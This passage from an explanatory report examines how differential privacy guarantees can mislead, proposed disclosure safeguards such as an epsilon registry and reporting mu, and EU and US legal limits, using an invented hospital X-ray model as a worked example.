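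Seeman and Susser write that these problems don't follow automatically from using differential privacy, that older methods share some of them, and that the technique is a major advance. They cite Apple as a company with very large privacy budgets and too little transparency. Tang's team had already criticised Apple's settings. Seeman and Susser also write that Google and Facebook use differential privacy to justify collecting more data for targeted advertising, but they give no example of data collection that began or expanded for this reason.

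### Surveillance and group harms

In *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), Murphy, a law professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, and Shrishak, who works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' Enforce unit, argue that engineers have reduced privacy to confidentiality. Confidentiality is a property of data, whereas the law treats privacy as a right of people. They argue that this reduction lets a company call its surveillance private if it keeps the data confidential. They also warn that privacy technology can create a business opportunity for data processing that the law or customers would otherwise have prevented.

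Seeman and Susser are also concerned about harm to groups. When a company profiles people, a decision based on a pattern can hurt someone whom no one has identified. They mention a case in which American Express cut a man's credit limit because his shopping resembled that of people who paid late. Differential privacy could hide every one of those late payers and leave the pattern intact. As with the smoker and his insurer, the definition does not protect against this harm, so a company that cites the guarantee in answer to complaints about profiling has not addressed them.

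The report's two case studies only partly concern differential privacy. One is Apple's 2021 plan to detect child abuse images by comparing codes made from people's photos with a database of known images. The plan relied on cryptography, and critics feared that governments could use it to search for other content. The other is the Privacy Sandbox. Murphy and Shrishak concentrate on its Topics system, which inferred people's interests from their browsing so that advertisers could target them. They consider "privacy washing" a reasonable description because the system kept behavioural prediction in a different form.

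Apple abandoned its plans after outside experts objected, and Google abandoned its own after few companies adopted its system. The cases therefore document failed attempts to present contested practices as private. Neither Murphy and Shrishak nor Seeman and Susser cite a regulator that approved data collection because of a differential privacy guarantee. Such approval remains a fear, whereas large privacy budgets, missing privacy units and exact data kept beside noisy data are documented. The default setting in Apple's photo search is also documented, although any harm it did is not.

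### What defenders can reply

A published guarantee can be checked, while a promise to "take your privacy seriously" can't. OhmConnect, an energy company, shared figures based on customers' electricity use, and the technical paper reported ε = 0.843. Its calculation started from ε = 6.8 and multiplied it by 0.124, the fraction of customers sampled. Ted pointed out that the correct formula is

ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = 4.72

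Because of the error, a guarantee that lets a 50% suspicion grow to 99% appeared to stop it at 70%. Ted could find the error because the paper gave the numbers. Tang's team had to take Apple's software apart to learn the same kind of fact, and an ordinary user could do neither. The reply therefore works as a defense of companies that publish ε, the unit and the reset period, but not of those that publish only the name of the method.

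Defenders can also argue that organisations would collect much of this data anyway. Schneider and colleagues observe that most companies don't use this kind of anonymisation and analyse exact customer records on secure servers. Replacing those records with noisy ones would be an improvement even at a high ε. But this defence works only if the noisy data replaces exact data. Google's reports were a second source of data alongside the cookies. Apple says it doesn't collect users' emails to train its models, so the noisy signals about the emails' topics are new information. That collection is voluntary and may be harmless, but its defenders can't say it would have happened without the guarantee.

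The remaining reply is that useful statistics need some data. A hospital can't learn which treatment works without patients' records, and a phone maker can't find out which websites drain batteries without information from phones. Seeman and Susser accept this for medical research that benefits the public. They object when a company uses the same reasoning for targeted advertising, and suggest asking who the statistics are useful to and for what purpose. Two organisations using the same ε could give different answers.

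## Safeguards proposed against misuse

The four ways of misleading people with a privacy guarantee need different remedies. Publishing ε, the unit of privacy and the reset period would show when a guarantee is too weak or too vague to mean much. Disclosure helps less when an organization keeps exact data beside the noisy data, or applies a sound guarantee to data that nobody should have collected. Those are mainly problems for the law. Disclosure is still almost entirely voluntary, and the binding rules on data collection and deceptive advertising don't mention ε.

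### Publishing the details of a guarantee

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy. They found no consensus on how to choose ε and little sharing of experience. They proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public database in which organisations would have to describe the protection of each dataset:

1. The routes by which one person's data can affect what others see, such as film recommendations or audience counts for advertisers.
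2. The unit of privacy.
3. The ε for each unit along each route.
4. The "burn rate", or how fast each person's privacy loss grows over time.
5. The total loss at which the organisation stops using the data.
6. The variant of differential privacy.
7. The reasons for all these choices.

Organisations would have to list the routes because two systems with the same very large ε can expose people very differently. Dwork and colleagues imagine two systems for finding out how many people in a database floss. One publishes each person's answer by name, with negligible noise added. The other publishes only the total number of flossers, also with negligible noise. Neither system has a meaningful privacy guarantee, but the first reveals whether each person flosses.

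Another proposed safeguard is for researchers to report the privacy loss from analyses they never publish. Suppose a researcher publishes one statistic if the Speaker of the House is in the data and a different one if not. The choice of statistic then reveals whether the Speaker is in the data, however much noise is added to the published value.

Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would volunteer such details. A company may believe that secrecy improves security, that customers couldn't interpret the numbers, or that a precise statement creates legal risk if its practice later changes. They therefore called for a "right to know" disclosure law, which would let researchers and regulators, as well as customers, examine companies' practices. Publishing ε takes a company little effort, because it must already know the value, and discloses nothing about the people in the data.

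The existing registry of differential privacy deployments is voluntary. Oblivious, an Irish privacy company, began it in 2024, and OpenDP hosts it. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposed that NIST take it over, and Altman and colleagues counted more than 30 entries by December 2025. Harvard SEAS's announcement, *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, names Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the organisations that reported their own systems, and describes NIST's decision on hosting as pending.

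OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they contain, so a company with a weak privacy guarantee can reach a high tier by describing it fully.

The direct evidence for the registry comes from a user study, *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, in which Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype and asked practitioners how they might use it. Many thought it could become a hub for the field, but the study didn't test whether it would make engineers choose smaller privacy budgets. There is better evidence that disclosure exposes mistakes, since Ted could correct OhmConnect's ε only because the company had published its calculation.

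A registry could also make weak guarantees look normal. According to Altman and colleagues, engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks. The best-known list is on the blog that Damien Desfontaines, the critic of the ban on noise, writes as Ted. An engineer who finds ten systems with ε = 8 may conclude that 8 is safe. Altman and colleagues hope for the opposite, that regulators will use the registry to ask why a company lacks a protection that similar systems have. That requires regulators to read the registry and have the power to act on the company's answer.

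### Questions for buyers and regulators

NIST's 2025 guidelines, by Near and colleagues, are for people who have to judge someone else's privacy claim. They arrange the factors to check in a pyramid. Direct measures of the guarantee, such as ε, are at the top. Things that can undermine it, such as poor security, are in the middle, and underlying factors, such as how the organisation collects the data, are at the base. Each layer depends on the ones below, so a small ε gives little protection if a thief can copy the original records.

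The pyramid prompts a buyer to check for exact data stored alongside the noisy results, which a published ε would not reveal. But companies do not have to follow the guidelines, which set no limit on ε. Gary Howarth, a co-author, told NIST that "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." In a 2023 draft, Near and colleagues presented the guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings and allow certification. Until such a standard exists, a vendor can answer every question honestly and still sell a system with ε = 50. W3C's *Considerations for Reviewing Differential Privacy Systems (for Non-Differential Privacy Experts)* (2026), a draft note, has a similar purpose.

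Experts do not yet agree on what a standard for privacy labels should require. For *We Need a Standard* (2026), Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 experts about a label modelled on food labels. Almost all wanted its contents to be standardised, and seven said that people often overlook the unit of privacy. Five considered an ε of 4 or less common or ideal. One said that an ε above 10 gives "basically no privacy", while another accepted values up to 20 for data with many variables.

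One expert cited 1/√n as a practical guideline for δ, where n is the number of people. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, δ would be 1%. A procedure that published each patient's full record with a probability of 1% would meet this guideline and expose about 100 people. A label with blank spaces for ε and δ would let a company write in such a value and appear transparent, so a useful standard also needs to limit these values.

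Some of the experts also feared that people would compare the numbers and draw wrong conclusions, and one worried that organisations would use accuracy figures to persuade people to give up privacy. Dibia and colleagues did not test the label on the public.

### One number for a trained model

A developer can make the same model look more private by choosing a larger δ. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a 2026 guest post on Desfontaines's blog, Kulynych compares two systems that add bell-curve noise. One has ε = 6 at a δ of one in 100,000, and the other has ε = 8 at a δ of one in a billion. The first system is less private, because its ε would be more than 8 at a δ of one in a billion.

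Kulynych recommends reporting a single number, μ (mu), instead. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two bell curves of the same width. An attacker sees one number drawn from one of the curves and has to guess which curve it came from. If a model satisfies the guarantee for μ, telling whether someone's data was in its training set is at least as hard as making that guess. When μ is 0, the curves coincide and the attacker learns nothing. An attacker who starts with even odds guesses correctly at most Φ(μ/2) of the time, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

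In one of Kulynych's examples, a model trained with DP-SGD has ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 and μ = 1.57. Someone who knows only ε and δ can't rule out an attacker who is right 99.97% of the time. Someone who knows μ can lower that limit to 78%, because μ describes the model's privacy far more precisely.

Reporting μ would make stated guarantees easier to compare and to check, because auditors measure how often an attack succeeds. It also creates a new way to mislead, because the 78% is an average and some individuals can be much more exposed. With μ = 1.57, an attacker who wrongly identifies only 1 in 1,000 outsiders as members might still correctly identify 64 in 1,000 members. Kulynych also notes that μ doesn't suit every method and describes randomised response poorly. Because μ doesn't specify the unit of privacy either, it should replace only one line of a disclosure.

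### A disclosure for a hospital model

In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 40,000 images from 12,000 patients. A one-page disclosure could include the registry's items and the accuracy figures the experts requested, and address the concerns about purpose and participation.

| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. What leaves the hospital | The model's weights go to five partner hospitals. The original X-rays stay in the archive, where 12 staff can open them. |
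| 2. Who has the guarantee | Each of the 12,000 patients, for all of their X-rays together. Patients in the public X-ray collection used for pretraining have none. |
| 3. Strength | ε = 2, δ = one in a million, μ = 0.45, including the tests used to choose settings. Someone who starts at 50% can guess correctly whether a patient is in the data at most 59% of the time. |
| 4. Loss over time | The hospital trains a new version each year. After five versions ε is about 4.9 and μ is 1.0, and the hospital stops using these records. |
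| 5. Accuracy | Of 1,000 pneumonias, the model misses 80 without privacy and 95 with it. For patients over 70 it misses 100 and 140. The hospital's limit is 120 for any age group, so it does not use the model for patients over 70. |
| 6. Purpose | Flagging X-rays for a radiologist to check. Partners may not use the model for insurance or advertising. |
| 7. Who decided and who checked | A panel of patients and doctors set the limit on ε before training. An outside auditor tested the code, which is public. |

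A reader can check some of these entries against each other. Five independent releases, each with μ = 0.45, have a combined μ of 0.45 × √5, or about 1.0, so the fourth entry agrees with the third. If the hospital had quoted ε = 2 per X-ray, a patient with ten images would have had a bound of 20. The fifth entry shows that patients over 70 contributed their X-rays to a model that their own hospital won't use on them, a disadvantage that an average would hide.

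Few patients would read the whole table. Ten of Dibia's experts supported a short summary with technical details underneath. Here, entries 2, 5 and 6 could be the summary. The other entries are mainly for regulators, researchers and partner hospitals.

### Checking the claim

An outsider can recalculate a published ε but can't tell from the number whether the software adds the right noise. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 libraries and found 13 privacy violations, which is good evidence that independent testing works. The team released its testing tool as open-source software, according to a post by two of its members on Desfontaines's blog. Near and colleagues advise organisations to use existing libraries instead of writing their own, because private algorithms, like encryption, are easy to get wrong.

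Open code lets others look for mistakes, but someone has to look and the developer has to respond. Opacus's code was already open when someone reported a problem with how it handled dataset size, and the audit found a similar problem more than two years later. The hospital could also publish one version of its code and run another, so an auditor would need to see the real training run. The disclosure should name the auditor so that readers know whether the hospital or its supplier employs them.

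Neither NIST's guidelines nor the voluntary registry requires such an audit. Organisations could instead publish the results of attacks on their models, but one of Dibia's experts worried that this would become privacy theatre, because such results often describe the risk to the average person and understate the worst case.

### European limits on collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the collection of personal data whatever the value of ε. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in incompatible ways, with an allowance for scientific research. Under data minimisation, the data must be limited to what those purposes require. A company that breaks these principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the hospital wanted to add patients'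 shopping records to its pneumonia model, it would have to show that it needed them, even if the model had a strong privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy complicates data minimisation, however, because noise reduces accuracy less in larger datasets. A developer could argue, perhaps in good faith, that 10,000 records are enough at ε = 2 but that ε = 1 requires 20,000 for the same accuracy. Stronger privacy would then become a legal reason to collect more data.

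A differential privacy guarantee may also take a model outside the GDPR, which doesn't cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, its developer has to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries, considering all the means they could reasonably be expected to use. The Board mentions differential privacy as a technique that can help, but it sets no ε and leaves national regulators to judge each case. The opinion guides those regulators and does not bind companies directly.

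The Board concluded that if a company collects data unlawfully but then makes its model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to using the model, and the unlawful collection should not affect that use. Regulators can still punish the collection and, in serious cases, order the company to delete the data or the model. Without such an order, a company could be fined for taking patients' records and still keep the model it trained on them, and a strong differential privacy guarantee would make this easier.

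The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would narrow the law further. Data would count as personal only for organisations that could reasonably identify the people in it. The package would also let the Commission set criteria for when coded records stop being personal data for certain organisations. The EU's highest court had already ruled in September 2025 that coded data is not necessarily personal for everyone who receives it.

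If the hospital sent coded X-rays to a technology company that had no key to the codes, the amended GDPR might not apply to the company's use of the X-rays, and purpose limitation would then no longer restrict that use. Murphy and Shrishak object that the change would encourage companies to use privacy technology to avoid people's rights, and would leave harms to groups unaddressed. The amendments were still proposals when they wrote in March 2026.

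### False claims in the United States

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of a way to identify anyone from what remains. It can also do so if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is "very small". The rules don't set a value of ε, but the expert could cite one. HIPAA no longer restricts the use of data that passes either test, so here too a privacy guarantee can remove limits on what the data is used for.

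The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about privacy. In February 2024 it announced a case against Avast, which sold software that it said would block online tracking. According to the FTC, Avast told users that it would share their data only in anonymous and aggregate form. A subsidiary then sold their browsing histories, with a unique identifier for each browser, to more than 100 companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data for advertising, and delete the data it had transferred and the algorithms derived from it.

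States can act as well. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software used AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures if it kept advertising them.

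Neither case involved differential privacy, but the same law would cover a false claim about ε. It could also cover one that is literally true. If a company advertised "differential privacy" at ε = 920, the FTC could argue that the phrase misled people, and Cummings's surveys would help show how people understood it. However, a claim is deceptive only if it is likely to affect people's decisions. The FTC normally presumes that explicit claims do, but a company could reply that privacy promises hardly changed what people shared in Smart's experiments.

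Enforcement also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that publishes ε = 2 can be penalised if the true value is 4, while one that says it "uses advanced privacy techniques" is much harder to prove wrong. A disclosure law would remove that advantage. The FTC also generally has no authority over non-profits, which include many US hospitals, so a false claim by the hospital in the example might be a matter for its state's attorney general.

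### Accuracy for every group

Mohammadi and colleagues found that few medical studies compared accuracy between demographic groups, and they call for fairness audits and standard reporting. Journals, hospitals and regulators could require such reports before there is agreement about ε.

Accuracy is hardest to measure for small groups, which also have the most to lose. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 50 pneumonias in patients over 70 and the model misses seven, or 140 per 1,000. Chance alone could make the measured rate differ from the true one by nearly 100 per 1,000 in either direction, so the hospital can't be confident that the true rate exceeds its limit of 120. Narrowing the uncertainty to 20 per 1,000 would take about 1,160 cases. For a disease that affects five patients, the hospital can't reliably report how well the model works.

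The accuracy report can also reveal something about the test patients. Adding Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the count of seven would typically change it by 1.4, or 28 per 1,000, which is less than the uncertainty from chance. The hospital would still have to add the privacy loss to its running total.

A hospital should also set its minimum accuracy before training, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the private model achieves. The warfarin simulation suggests that a sensible minimum is for the model to do at least as well for patients as current practice. The private models of 2014 failed that test at ε ≤ 5, because giving everyone the standard dose was safer. Companies that sell X-ray software in the United States normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which examines how well the software detects disease. This is the closest existing rule to a binding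 threshold, but a model a hospital builds for its own use may never go through that review.

Decision rules that tolerate noise work better for published counts than for trained models. Under Pujol's remedy for voting materials, a place gets its ballots whenever it is likely enough to qualify, which can be calculated only if the distribution of the noise is known. Nobody has an equally simple formula for how noise during training changes one patient's risk score. The hospital can still lower the threshold for flagging an image, or send borderline images to a second radiologist. Both would catch more pneumonias, and the burden would fall on staff, as extra work, instead of on patients.

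### Who sets ε

Seeman and Susser propose that experts and lay people, including those whose data is used, together set an upper limit on ε, the privacy budget, for carefully chosen analyses. In their hypothetical hospital, a later clinical trial fails to reproduce the findings and the researchers complain that the budget was too small, but patients who would have preferred a smaller one had no say in it. Seeman and Susser also propose that organisations publish the risky inferences their data would still allow.

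Hospitals are not obliged to follow this proposal. The nearest legal requirement is in the GDPR, which makes organisations assess high-risk uses of data in advance and seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". The hospital can therefore decide whether to ask patients, and it need not ask them about ε. Dwork and colleagues mention that regulators could also set the limit themselves. A regulator has more expertise and power than a panel of patients, but a single limit for all hospitals would not reflect differences in how sensitive and useful their data are.

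A panel could work with odds, which people in Nanayakkara's experiment understood fairly well, instead of ε. The hospital could explain that if a neighbour is 10% sure that someone is in the data, one version of the model could make the neighbour at most 45% sure. Five versions over five years could raise that limit to 94%. A panel that hears only the first figure might approve a privacy loss it would have refused if it had heard the second. It should also hear how many cases of pneumonia the private model would miss, because the patients who supply the data may later depend on the model's accuracy.

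Seeman and Susser acknowledge that participation is difficult. Competing interests can take over the process, and distrust of experts can lead people to ignore good technical advice. During the 2020 census, data users and the people in the data fought over the settings. A panel of 12 patients may include nobody with a rare disease, even though patients with rare diseases usually face the greatest risk from weak privacy and lose the most accuracy under strong privacy.

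### What the hospital could still do

If the hospital wanted the benefits of a privacy guarantee without its costs, the safeguards would catch some of its methods better than others:

| What the hospital does | What could stop it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ε = 50 and advertises "differential privacy" | Registry, deception law | It doesn't have to publish ε |
| Reports ε = 2 per X-ray as if it were per patient | Disclosure of the unit, audit | Both are voluntary |
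| Leaves the original X-rays on an insecure server | NIST's questions, health privacy law | The published ε stays the same, so outsiders may notice only after a leak |
| Adds shopping records to the training data | Purpose limitation and data minimisation in the EU | It can argue that it needs them for accuracy |
| Uses a model that fails older patients | Accuracy report by age, a limit set in advance | It may have too few cases to detect the failure |

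A disclosure law would close the gaps in the first two rows by requiring the hospital to publish both ε and its unit. Regular inspections would help with the third. The last two would remain open to argument even under strict rules, because they require judgement about what is necessary and what is accurate enough.

Patients could also be harmed even if the hospital followed every safeguard. Suppose one of its partners breaks its contract by passing the model to a life insurer, which uses it to look for signs of lung damage in applicants' X-rays and raises their premiums. The hospital can't recall the weights. In the EU, the insurer would need a legal basis for using the X-rays, but if the model counts as anonymous, the hospital's patients have no rights over it. Some applicants may never have visited the hospital. The privacy guarantee still holds for the original patients, with ε unchanged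 at 2.
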